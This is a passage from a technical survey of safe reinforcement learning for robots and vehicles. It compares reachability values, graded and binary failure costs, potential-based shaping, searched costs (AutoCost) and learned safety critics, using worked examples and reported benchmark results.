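| Present margin | Improved | 100% | 70% | 0.103 |
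| Learned value | Ordinary | 100% | 90% | 0.115 |

The three methods tie on collisions. All three also lost reward for colliding, which may have been enough to prevent it. The second measure is stricter, because a run counts as a success only if the car also stays on the road and does not turn too far off course. The learned value did better than the present margin on this measure, with ten successes to seven, but this is weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear about one time in five. The variant with the present margin was also at a disadvantage because its cost stayed at 0 until the car had touched the obstacle or lost stability, so it gave hardly any early warning. A graded cost that rises before contact would have made a fairer comparison.

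Jiang and colleagues also tested the policy in the real car at about 15 metres per second with electronic stability control switched off. Both the policy and a conventional planner and controller cleared the obstacle, but the policy had a lower peak sideways speed (0.67 against 1.24 metres per second) and a smaller peak steering angle (4.96 against 11.25 degrees). Jiang and colleagues describe only one comparison, and the two systems differed in much more than their safety signal, so the test shows that the policy works outside simulation but not that the reachability value caused the improvement.

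### Safe Score Matching

When an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left or right may be safe, while anything in between leads to a crash. Most policies in deep reinforcement learning output one preferred action plus some random variation around it, so they can't represent both options and may settle on the middle. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) therefore uses a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into an action over several small steps and can produce either swerve.

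Their algorithm divides states much as Yu and colleagues do. A safety critic estimates the worst future margin for each action. To decide whether a state is still safe, the algorithm samples one action from the policy, makes slightly altered copies of it, and checks whether the critic rates any of them as safe. If so, training moves the policy towards higher-reward actions among those the critic rates as safe. If not, it moves the policy towards actions with a smaller worst violation.

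They tested it on two simulated robots with a speed limit, using five training runs per method. The cost is the number of steps per episode above the limit, so the score is a failure count. These are the averages:

| Method | What training aims for | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Average cost under 25 | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
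| ALGD (diffusion policy) | Average cost under 25 | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| RAC | Smallest worst violation | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | Low chance of any violation | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching (diffusion policy) | Smallest worst violation | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost on both robots, with little loss of reward. ALGD is the most useful comparison because it also uses a diffusion policy but limits the average total cost. However, its target was only to keep cost below 25, not close to zero, and it missed even that target on HalfCheetah.

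A worst-moment criterion does not guarantee safety. RAC, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses one, yet two of its five runs on HalfCheetah broke the speed limit at almost every step. In a separate test on a driving task, Li, Kim and Herbert found that a diffusion policy earned more reward at a lower cost than an ordinary policy under the same limit on average cost, so some of the improvement in the table may come from the type of policy.

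The method had the best or nearly the best task performance on two simulated drones and an F-16 aircraft. When it predicted that a starting state was safe, it was also right more often than any other method on the F-16 and on the drone that flew in three dimensions. On the simpler drone, which kept flying close to the edge of its permitted altitude, it classed the fewest states as safe, and RESPO's predictions were correct more often.

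### Choosing the margin

Distance is an obvious margin for a car, but many failures have no obvious margin. A designer can often build one by combining simpler terms. For one of their humanoid tasks, Chen and colleagues take the worst of three numbers: a balance score based on the robot's height and tilt, the distance to an approaching ball, and a contact term that is 1 or −1. If no measurement is available, a margin that takes only the values +1 and −1 still has the right sign. Researchers have also learned margins from labelled images.

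Discounting removes some of this freedom. A real car can't travel 2 metres into a wall, so someone has to choose the margin that the simulator records on contact. With the equation of Fisac and colleagues at $\gamma=0.99$, recording −1 from contact onwards gives the doomed car a value of about −0.5. Recording −0.1 instead gives it a value of about +0.3, so the critic classifies it as safe. Without discounting, both choices give the car a negative value, which classifies it as unsafe.

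### Errors near zero

A critic with a small error gets the sign wrong only where the true value is close to zero, but that is where the agent has to decide whether to brake. Li, Kim and Herbert make this precise. If the critic is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, it can mistake an unsafe state for a safe one only when the true value is within $\varepsilon$ of zero. With an error of up to half a metre, it might judge the moving car safe at 9.6 metres from the wall but never at 9.4. Requiring an estimated value of at least half a metre prevents this mistake, but may also rule out cars up to 11 metres away that could have stopped in time.

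The difficulty is finding $\varepsilon$. Li, Kim and Herbert kept their threshold at zero and say it is hard to know when such a bound holds for a critic trained on constantly changing data. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) calculates bounds that provably enclose the discounted value everywhere, including between grid points, but its method needs a grid, which is impractical for a humanoid. Discounts that preserve the sign also give failures far in the future values very close to zero. A violation of half a metre 500 steps ahead has a value of −0.003 at $\gamma=0.99$, and a neural network could easily get the sign of such a small number wrong.

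### Random dynamics

Safe Score Matching and the method of Yu and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the result varies by chance, averaging the worst margins can hide failures. Suppose an action leads to a worst margin of +3 metres nine times out of ten and −1 metre otherwise. The average is +2.6 metres, although one attempt in ten ends in a crash.

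RESPO avoids this by going back to the failure flag. It learns the probability $\phi(s)$ that the agent will ever fail, using the flag $i(s)$:

$$\phi(s)=\max\left\{i(s),\ \min_a \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s')\right]\right\}$$

It then uses $\phi(s)$ to decide how to weight reward against safety. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) likewise defines a discounted value as the probability that the agent stays safe until a random end time. Both give a probability with a clear meaning, but they lose how close the agent came to failing. Ganai and colleagues list this as a limitation of the field: reachability methods based on probabilities work only if the cost is binary.

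The alternative is to keep the margin and assume the worst-case disturbance. Some methods train a second policy to control the disturbance and make the agent fail. This requires known limits on the disturbance, and the result can be very cautious. If the car's brakes usually slow it by 5 metres per second every second but could occasionally slow it by only 4, its worst-case stopping distance is 12.5 metres. Its value at 12 metres from the wall is therefore −0.5, even if the brakes are almost never that weak.

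## Does lowering a graded cost lower the number of failures?

Suppose a designer has to choose between two policies for the wheeled robot. Policy A takes 20 steps to pass an obstacle at a distance of 60 centimetres and never hits anything. Policy B stays at least a metre from every obstacle in 95% of episodes. In the other 5%, it drives straight into an obstacle, which ends the episode. The graded costs over the last five steps of those episodes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

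Policy A's graded cost is 0.4 at each of the 20 steps, so its total is 8 per episode. Policy B's total is 3 in an episode with a crash and 0 otherwise, and it averages 0.15 per episode. An algorithm that minimises the expected total graded cost will therefore select policy B, even though it is the only one that crashes.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected graded total | 8 | 0.15 | B |
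| Expected highest graded cost in an episode | 0.4 | 0.05 | B |
| Failure probability | 0 | 0.05 | A |
| Highest graded cost in any episode | 0.4 | 1 | A |

Scoring each episode by its highest cost removes the effect of time spent near the obstacle, but averaging these scores still lets 19 clean episodes offset one crash. Taking the worst case over all episodes ranks the policies correctly, as a reachability value does when nothing is random. In a CMDP, a limit of 1 on the graded total would rule out policy A and allow policy B, while a limit of 0.01 on the flag total would rule out B and allow A.

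A crash can even lower the total graded cost. If policy A turned into the obstacle as soon as it came within 60 centimetres, moving 20 centimetres per step, its costs would be 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, for a total of 2.8 instead of 8. The total is lower because the crash ends the episode before the robot incurs the costs of driving past. Losing the reward for reaching its goal may deter the robot, but the cost signal itself favours the crash. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the opposite effect for rewards, in which a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

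Policy B's lower graded total would be a good reason to prefer it if driving at 60 centimetres were risky in itself. Suppose a slipping wheel could throw the robot into the obstacle with probability $p$ at each step. Policy A would then fail with probability $1-(1-p)^{20}$, which exceeds 5% when $p$ is above about 0.26%. So whether a lower graded total means fewer failures depends on how often driving close to the obstacle leads to contact.

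Total cost also grows with the amount of driving, as it did on the racing route in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*. On that route, policies trained with danger scores had a mean cost of 22.1 over five training runs, compared with 10.7 over two runs for a matched Lagrangian PPO. They also had more frequent catastrophes (8.0% compared with 2.5%), but the paper warns that its cost rankings are "not a safety ordering".

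### What a graded total can guarantee

A graded total does put a ceiling on failures if the graded cost is never lower than the failure flag. With $i_t$ as the flag and $c_t$ as the graded cost at step $t$,

$$P(\text{failure})\le\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t i_t\right]\le\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]$$

The first two quantities are equal if failure ends the episode, and otherwise the bound is looser. If the algorithm discounts the costs, the bound applies only to the discounted probability of failure. The cost of a failure can be lower than 1. Lederer and colleagues assume that unsafe states have a minimum cost $\hat c$, in which case the bound is the undiscounted total cost divided by $\hat c$.

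The upper bound on failure probability is 0.15 for policy B, three times the true value, and 8 for policy A, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A smaller upper bound doesn't imply a lower failure rate, so the bounds can't be used to rank the two policies. The expected highest cost gives tighter upper bounds, 0.4 for policy A and 0.05 for policy B, but policy B's is still smaller.

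A policy with a graded total of exactly 0 never fails, but a policy that never fails can still have a nonzero graded total, as policy A shows. The flag total is 0 if and only if the policy never fails. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the flag this way, counting a state as feasible if the expected flags from that state add up to at most 0.

In practice, the bound is most useful when the added cost is small. Achiam and colleagues chose their combined training cost because it is an upper bound on the flag. Any policy that keeps the combined total within the limit therefore keeps the flag total within it too, with some room for estimation errors. However, CPO came close to meeting the limit even without the added cost.

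A designer can control the size of the gap by keeping the full flag for failures and adding the graded cost of unfailed states with a small weight $b$. Before policy B crashes, its warnings add up to $0.2+0.4+0.6+0.8=2$, so the two expected totals are

$$J_A=8b\qquad\qquad J_B=0.05\,(1+2b)=0.05+0.1b$$

Policy A ranks first when $8b<0.05+0.1b$, so $b$ must be below about 0.0063. At $b=0.005$ the totals are 0.04 and 0.0505, both close enough to the failure probabilities to be informative. Setting $b=1$ restores the original graded cost, and policy B ranks first by a wide margin.

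The threshold falls as failures become rarer. If policy B crashed in one episode out of 1,000, $b$ would have to be below about 0.000125, and a step taken ten centimetres from an obstacle would then add about 0.0001. If the warnings in an episode always total at most $W$, the weighted total ranks two policies correctly whenever their failure probabilities differ by more than $bW$. With $W=8$ and $b=0.005$, this guarantees a correct ranking only for differences above 4 percentage points, which is far too coarse for comparing two good policies.

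This is awkward, because rare failures are the main reason for adding warnings. A tiny weight on the warnings can still help, since they are the only cost the agent receives in a batch of episodes without a failure, and a Lagrangian method multiplies them by $\lambda$, which may be large. The method multiplies the failure flag by the same $\lambda$, so the ranking doesn't change.

### Shaping that cancels along the path

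There is a way to add a graded signal of any size without changing the ranking. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed *potential-based shaping*, which adds a guiding reward to the task's own reward. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses reward for going down, so no round trip brings a net gain. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the extra reward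 doesn't change how policies rank by total reward, which matters here because policies A and B need not be optimal.

The proof is mostly a matter of cancelling terms. Over a path of $T$ steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the last state is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the policy has no influence on where an episode starts.

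The same algebra works for costs. Suppose the potential is the wheeled robot's graded cost, and we add $F$ to the failure flag. For simplicity, we also assume that $\gamma=1$ and that every episode starts more than a metre from any obstacle. When policy B drives into an obstacle, each of the first four steps raises the potential by 0.2 and so adds a cost of 0.2. The episode ends at contact, so the potential there must be 0, and the last step has a cost of $1+(0-0.8)=0.2$. The total cost of the crash is still 1, but it is now spread equally over five steps, beginning 80 centimetres from the obstacle. Policy A incurs a cost of 0.4 as it comes within 60 centimetres, 0 while it drives past, and $-0.4$ as it leaves. The expected totals are 0 for policy A and 0.05 for policy B, which are exactly their failure probabilities.

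In a CMDP, the shaped total differs from the flag total by the average starting potential. If episodes start close to obstacles, the designer has to lower the cost limit by that amount. Redistributed costs preserve each run's total, and *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* shows that redistribution therefore leaves the Lagrangian objective unchanged for every policy and every $\lambda$.

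#### What the guarantee requires

The potential has to be 0 wherever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko point out that this includes episodes cut short by a time limit. Suppose the robot's goal is 40 centimetres from a wall, and the designer forgets to set the potential to 0 there. Every successful trip would then end with 0.6 of uncancelled cost. A policy that stays in the middle of the room and crashes in 5% of episodes would look safer than one that always reaches its goal without crashing.

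*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies a drawback of setting the final potential to 0. In a task that rewards only reaching a goal, every finite run that misses the goal then gets the same total, however close it came. The paper's own method does not set the final potential to 0. With a final potential of 0, every run in which the wheeled robot avoids contact has a total of 0, whether it misses the obstacle by a metre or by a centimetre. A designer who wants the robot to keep its distance as a goal in itself can't get that from potential-based shaping.

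The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, while a learned estimate of danger changes during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time. Even so, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers it unresolved how the speed at which the guidance changes relates to the stability of learning. Another option, described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, is a 2022 method by Behboudian and colleagues that shrinks the shaping reward during training until only the original objective remains. With the weighted cost above, this would mean lowering $b$ to 0.

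These guarantees don't cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proves that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial value estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. For the wheeled robot, shaping is therefore the same as setting the critic's initial estimate of expected cost to 0.6 at a position 40 centimetres from an obstacle, then using the flags to correct it. A bad graded number slows learning but doesn't change what counts as safe.

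Müller and Kudenko show that an agent's initial estimates can matter a lot. On a 25-by-25 grid, they used the true value of each state as the potential, which is the best possible choice. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to perform steadily. Changing them to 0.01 solved that problem.

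The paper also discusses an effect of discounting that would matter for slow robots. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot ten centimetres from an obstacle has a potential of 0.9. If it moves less than about 9 millimetres closer in one step, the shaping cost for that step is negative, so the agent gets a small bonus for approaching the obstacle. The shaping costs still add up correctly over the whole path, but an agent early in training has not yet learned about the later steps.

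### Zero limits that the algorithms do not reach

In *AutoCost*, He and colleagues searched, without using potentials, for an additional cost that would bring failures down to zero, whatever it did to the total cost that the algorithm was minimising. Their experiments therefore directly test how that total is related to the number of failures. The robots had to reach a goal or push a box to one in Safety Gym. The dangers were hazards, which are floor areas the robot can drive through, and solid pillars.

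They first found that with a cost limit of 0.5, the average cost under CPO and Lagrangian PPO settled at about 0.5. With a limit of 0, neither algorithm reached 0, even after training had converged. The costs kept oscillating around the limit, and since a cost can't be negative, oscillating around 0 means occasional failures. This was probably partly because $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the excess over the limit. At a limit of 0, the excess is the remaining cost, so $\lambda$ grows more slowly as failures become rare.

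With a negative cost limit, CPO came close to zero violations (at −0.1) or reached zero (at −1), but its reward dropped sharply. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO's updates were based only on the cost. Lagrangian PPO did no better with a negative limit than with a limit of 0. He and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on the policy staying relatively the same. This is a little surprising, because $\lambda$ should grow without bound when the limit is always exceeded. Longer training might have given a different result.

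The original cost in these experiments may not always have been a flag. The main text says that recent methods usually use indicator costs, and the pillar tasks did. But the appendix defines the hazard cost as

$$c=\max(0,\ R-x)$$

where $R$ is the hazard's radius and $x$ is the distance to the hazard. If $x$ is measured from the centre, the cost is how deep the robot has gone in. A total of 0 still means that the robot never went in, so this doesn't affect the claims about zero violations. The averages above 0 are harder to interpret, because they mix depth with time. (Whether a test should count severity at all is a separate question.) A robot that clips the edge by a centimetre pays only 0.01, and no constant $\hat c$ separates failed states from safe ones, so the total no longer bounds the probability of failure. A cost that fades out at the edge may be part of the reason why the algorithms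 never stopped entering hazards, but it can't be the whole reason, because they also failed to reach zero with pillars.

### Three hand-made distance costs

He and colleagues then tried costs that change at every step, apparently in place of the original cost. Here $x_t$ is the distance to the nearest hazard or pillar at step $t$:

| Cost at step $t$ | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_{t-1}-x_t,\ 0)$ | Zero violations, poor reward | Nearly zero violations, satisfactory reward |
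| $x_{t-1}-x_t$ | Did not reach zero | Did not reach zero |
| 1 if $x_{t-1}-x_t\ge 0$, otherwise 0 | Zero violations, very poor reward | Nearly zero violations, very poor reward |

The cost in the first row adds up every centimetre by which the robot approaches the nearest danger. A robot can hardly cross a cluttered room without approaching something, so no useful policy has a total of 0. CPO sacrificed reward trying to meet the limit, as it did when the limit was negative, while Lagrangian PPO reached a reasonable compromise. He and colleagues conclude that a cost that suits one algorithm may harm another. This cost would still rank policy B ahead of policy A because, if we count only the last metre, policy A approaches by 0.4 metres in every episode and policy B by 0.05 metres on average.

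The cost in the last row does not depend on how far the robot moves. As written, the formula also gives a cost of 1 when the distance stays the same, so a robot that stands still incurs that cost at every step. The robot can avoid the cost only by constantly moving away from danger, which leaves little time for the task.

The signed cost in the middle row failed for a more interesting reason. Without discounting, its terms cancel:

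$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{t-1}-x_t)=x_0-x_T$$

The total measures only whether the robot finished nearer to danger than it started. If the robot starts a metre from a pillar, scrapes along it and finishes a metre and a half away, its total is −0.5, which is below a limit of 0. With discounting, the cancellation is nearly exact. At $\gamma=0.99$ each intermediate step leaves a small bonus for being far away, but the total still barely depends on contact. He et al. attribute the failure to the negative values, which make a zero limit meaningless, and conclude that a cost must not be negative.

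That conclusion is too broad. The signed cost is an undiscounted potential-based shaping term with potential $-x$. If it had been added to a failure flag, with the end of the episode handled properly, it would have left the ranking of policies unchanged. Used alone, it has no flag-based ranking to preserve, and its information about danger cancels out over the episode.

### Searching for a cost

Since none of the hand-made costs gave both zero violations and a good reward, He and colleagues let a program look for a better one. Its candidates were very small neural networks with eight inputs, the robot's laser readings of nearby hazards or pillars, and one hidden layer of four units. This makes 41 adjustable parameters in total. A sigmoid function keeps the cost from becoming negative. The problem has two levels:

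$$\min_\theta\ J_{\text{ex}}(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ R(\pi)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ J_{\text{ex}}(\pi)+J_{\text{in},\theta}(\pi)\le 0$$

$R$ is the expected reward, $J_{\text{ex}}$ is the expected total of the original cost, and $J_{\text{in},\theta}$ is that of the added cost with parameters $\theta$. The agent trains on the sum of both costs, but the search judges the added cost only by how much original cost the trained policy still has. It proceeds by trial and selection:

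1. The program draws 50 random sets of parameters.
2. For each set, it trains one agent with CPO and another with Lagrangian PPO.
3. It ranks the sets by the average original cost of the two trained agents and keeps the best 10%. If more than 10% have reached zero violations, it keeps those with the highest reward.
4. It creates the next generation by adding random noise to the survivors' parameters or multiplying them by random factors, and returns to the second step.

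The search ran on a single task, in which a simple robot called Point had to reach a goal among hazards. No candidate in the first generation achieved zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. He and colleagues chose the candidate with the highest reward among all those with zero violations. The program took about 54 hours, compared with about four hours for training on the same task without the search.

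They then added this cost to the original one in four tasks with the Point robot, combining the two goals with hazards and pillars. The search had used only one of these tasks. Averaged over five training runs, both algorithms reached zero violations in all four, but neither did with the original cost alone. The same happened when a two-wheeled car replaced the Point robot. This is good evidence that the added cost was not merely fitted to one task, though all the tasks come from the same simulator and use the same kind of laser readings. It is weaker evidence that the policies never fail, because an average of 0 over the logged training episodes can't rule out rare accidents.

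On a harder task with a four-legged robot, Lagrangian PPO with the added cost reached zero violations, but CPO did not learn the task with or without that cost, as it earned no meaningful reward. This doesn't fit the claim of zero violations "in all environments" in the paper's abstract. The abstract also describes the rewards as comparable with those of the baselines, but according to the body of the paper, the added cost lowered rewards for both algorithms.

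A map of the added cost shows high values just outside the hazard, so the cost in effect enlarges the hazard. He and colleagues therefore compared it with hand-enlarged margins of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3 times the original. The largest margin also gave zero violations, but with much less reward. They acknowledge that their selection rule may explain the difference, since it favours high-reward candidates once violations have reached zero. They report no results for margins between 1.75 and 3 times the original, and a margin in that range might have closed some of the gap in reward. Still, the search used only laser readings, whereas the hand-made margins required knowing each hazard's size and exact distance.

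### Zero violations without a low graded total

When He and colleagues plotted the sum of the original and added costs during training, they found that neither algorithm brought it down to the limit of 0. The original cost, however, quickly fell to 0. Like policy A, the robots ended up with a positive graded total and no failures.

The combined total could never have been 0. A sigmoid's output is always above 0, so if the cost comes from one, even a robot in an empty corner incurs a small cost at every step. An output of 0.01 would add 10 over 1,000 steps. The limit was therefore impossible to meet, as the negative limits were. The added cost gave the agent a reason to stay away from the hazard even after failures had stopped, and the lost reward is what one would expect from an agent always under pressure to lower its cost.

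The pressure may also have increased the penalty for each failure, so some of the improvement could come from that and not from the warnings near the hazard. A Lagrangian method that is over its limit by 10 raises $\lambda$ 200 times as fast as one that is over by 0.05, and $\lambda$ multiplies the original cost too. The experiment with negative limits partly tests this. A limit of −1 keeps the algorithm always over by at least 1, and it didn't help Lagrangian PPO, but the combined total probably exceeded its limit by much more than 1.

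He and colleagues also removed the original cost and trained on the added cost alone. The agents had far fewer violations than those trained only on the original cost, so the graded number carried most of the useful information. But neither algorithm reached zero violations. The authors suspect this is because the search had tested candidate costs only in combination with the original cost. The result supports keeping the failure signal in the training cost. The weighting of policies A and B also suggests this, because a graded cost alone treats contact as only slightly worse than almost touching.

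More recent work has tried to make the extra pressure temporary. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) presents MICE, which adds an intrinsic cost based on a memory of earlier experience. This is meant to correct the same underestimation of costs that *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* found with sparse signals. MICE's cost estimates were significantly higher than those of the other methods and gradually converged to the true cost that the designer specified. On Safety Gym navigation tasks with several hazards, MICE earned more reward while staying within the cost limit.

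The paper also includes the control that *AutoCost* lacks. Replacing the memory-based cost with fixed constants of 3, 5 or 15 gave worse results. At least for MICE, then, a heavier penalty everywhere is not a substitute for an extra cost that depends on where the agent is.

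## Where the graded number comes from, and what its errors cost

A laser can measure how far the wheeled robot is from an obstacle, but no sensor measures how close a robot hand is to dropping a cube. The failure flag is still easy to get, because anyone can see that the cube has fallen. To get the graded number, researchers have trained networks to predict it from flags or from labels on whole runs, and have had language models write code to compute it. All of these methods make errors, and rating a dangerous state as safe does a different kind of harm from rating a safe state as dangerous.

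### Turning flags into probabilities

A designer can easily tell that a robot has fallen but can't list in advance every state and action that leads to a fall. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, therefore train a safety critic $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the discounted probability that the agent will fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $i(s)$ as the failure flag, the critic learns to satisfy

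$$Q(s,a)=i(s)+\left(1-i(s)\right)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. The binary equation of Castellano and colleagues describes whether the agent could still avoid failure with the best possible actions. This one averages over chance and over what the policy actually does.

Suppose the wheeled robot passes through positions A, B and C on its way to a wall. At C it brakes, but one time in five the wheels slip and it hits the wall. The critic's estimates all start at 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The training target for braking at C is $0.9\times 1=0.9$ after a crash and 0 after a successful stop. Training minimises the squared error, so C's estimate settles at the average of the targets, $0.2\times 0.9=0.18$. B always leads to C, so its estimate settles at $0.9\times 0.18=0.162$, and A's settles at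 0.146.

Every flag was 0 or 1, but the critic's output is graded because it averages over runs that ended differently. The true probability of a crash is 0.2 at all three positions, but because of the discount, a threshold of 0.15 would let the robot drive on from A and would trigger an intervention only at B.

The estimate also depends on which policy's behaviour the critic learns from. Suppose that after entering a narrow gap, the current, cautious policy crashes 1% of the time and an untrained one crashes 40% of the time. A critic that learns from equal amounts of both would estimate the risk of entering the gap at about 20%, before discounting, although the current policy would almost always get through. To avoid this overestimate, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on recent runs in which it was already blocking risky actions.

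The critic needs failures to learn from, so it learns on an easier version of the task, where failures are acceptable. There the agent picks actions just below the risk threshold, which gives the critic the most data where a small error can change whether an action is allowed. In the real task, the agent samples several actions from its policy and discards those above the threshold. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk.

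A simulated four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second, then learned to run at 0.4. With this method, it fell about 5% of the time during the second stage. An agent without the critic fell about three times as often. On a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. In a separate test on this task, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 led the agent to cross the bridge instead of taking the long way round. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, Srinivasan and colleagues found that it dropped the cube less often with this method than with any other, but an agent with no safety critic did the task better. They describe the safe policy as sometimes too cautious.

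They also prove that the policy stays within the risk threshold throughout the second stage. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that its training data covers every state and action the agent will meet, but they don't assume that either condition holds in their experiments.

### Overestimating on purpose

Early in training, the critic has been trained on few failures, and the agent may fail because a risk estimate is too low. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) biases the critic towards overestimating risk by adding a training term that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. An action that the policy now favours but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate.

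For a critic stored as a table, setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives the size of the change:

$$Q(s,a)=B(s,a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Here $B$ is the ordinary estimate, $\pi$ is how often the policy chooses the action in that state, $\beta$ is how often the action appears there in the data, and $\alpha$ is a weight. If the policy chooses an action twice as often as it appears in the data, the action's estimated risk rises by $\alpha$. The change is zero when the two frequencies are equal.

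If the ordinary estimates are accurate, the average over the policy's choices is never too low, but the estimate for a single action can be. Suppose braking has a risk of 0.02 and swerving 0.10. The data contains 40% braking and 60% swerving, while the policy now brakes 80% of the time. With $\alpha=0.1$, the estimates are 0.12 for braking and 0.03 for swerving. The policy's average estimated risk rises from 0.036 to about 0.10, as intended, but swerving now looks safer than braking. This could matter because in practice the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. More braking in the data would restore the right order.

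Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with four training runs each. It reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task performance. CPO and a method with an ensemble of critics also ended up with almost no failures, so the advantage came early in training. Even with a failure limit of 0, the method had quite a few failures at first because the new critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the limits.

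### Predicted risk as a cost at every step

Both methods use their critic's estimates to block actions and as a constraint when updating the policy. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, use the predicted risk itself as the cost. Their agent trains on $r_t-\lambda p_t$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability that the current state and action lead to failure. The algorithm also ends an episode early when the prediction for the next step exceeds 0.9.

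The obvious way to train such a predictor is to show a classifier dangerous steps and safe ones. But nobody can be certain that a step is safe, since it might lead to a failure in some later run. Zhang and Guo instead contrast steps from failed runs with steps from all runs. For a step $x$, the classifier's ideal output $F(x)$ and the probability of failure are

$$F(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})}{p(x\mid\text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})+p(x)}\qquad\qquad P(\text{fail}\mid x)=\frac{F(x)}{1-F(x)}$$

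Suppose 10% of all steps belong to failed runs, and a certain view of an obstacle is five times as common in failed runs as overall. The true probability of failure given that view is then $0.1\times 5=0.5$. The classifier outputs $0.5/1.5=1/3$, and the conversion turns 1/3 back into 0.5.

The conversion works only if failed examples carry the right weight, which is 10% in this case. With equal numbers of failed and safe examples, it would overstate the risk, as the intrinsic fear model does. The published algorithm also stores only the last step before each failure as a dangerous example, so it may learn to recognise imminent failure better than distant danger.

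Accurate risk predictions matter because the penalty is large. Zhang and Guo derive a minimum value of $\lambda$ that makes every failed run score worse than any safe one, assuming that risk rises linearly until the failure. (The speeding car's risk would instead jump when its stopping distance exceeded the distance to the wall.) With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a starting risk of 0.1 and a failure at step 100, $\lambda$ has to be above 15. A predicted risk of 0.1 then subtracts more than 1.5 from the agent's reward at each step, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1.

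Adding up predictions also counts the same danger repeatedly. Before discounting, twenty steps with a 5% risk of the same later crash add up to the same total as one step on which a crash is certain.

In tests on four simulated robots, with three runs each, the method did about as well as one that predicts the future with a learned model of the environment, slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two. It earned far more reward for a given number of failures than a Lagrangian method or the method of Tessler and colleagues. Zhang and Guo did not test the penalty and the early stopping separately, so either could explain the advantage.

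### Labels on whole runs

A person may find it easier to judge a whole run than each of its thousand steps. But the training algorithm needs a number at every step, so it has to infer which steps led to a bad judgment.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, which splits each run into segments. An evaluator labels a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, but this product becomes tiny over long segments. A thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give 0.00004. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step and trains a classifier on the result. A step gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

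Harmless steps can therefore get a cost because of what happened elsewhere in the episode. Suppose each label covers a whole episode and 60% of the labelled episodes contain a collision. The starting position appears in every labelled episode, so it gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, the ideal classifier errs only by assigning cost to harmless steps. A policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit then also keeps the true cost within it.

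In seven of eleven benchmark tasks, RLSF reached at least about 80% of the performance of the best Lagrangian PPO run that knew the true cost. However, the tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step. A learned cost can also be useful for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues trained a four-legged robot using a cost learned with a simple one. On a circling task, the four-legged robot earned a reward of 2.00 and broke the constraint on 0.18% of steps with the borrowed cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost.

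#### Scores that multiply

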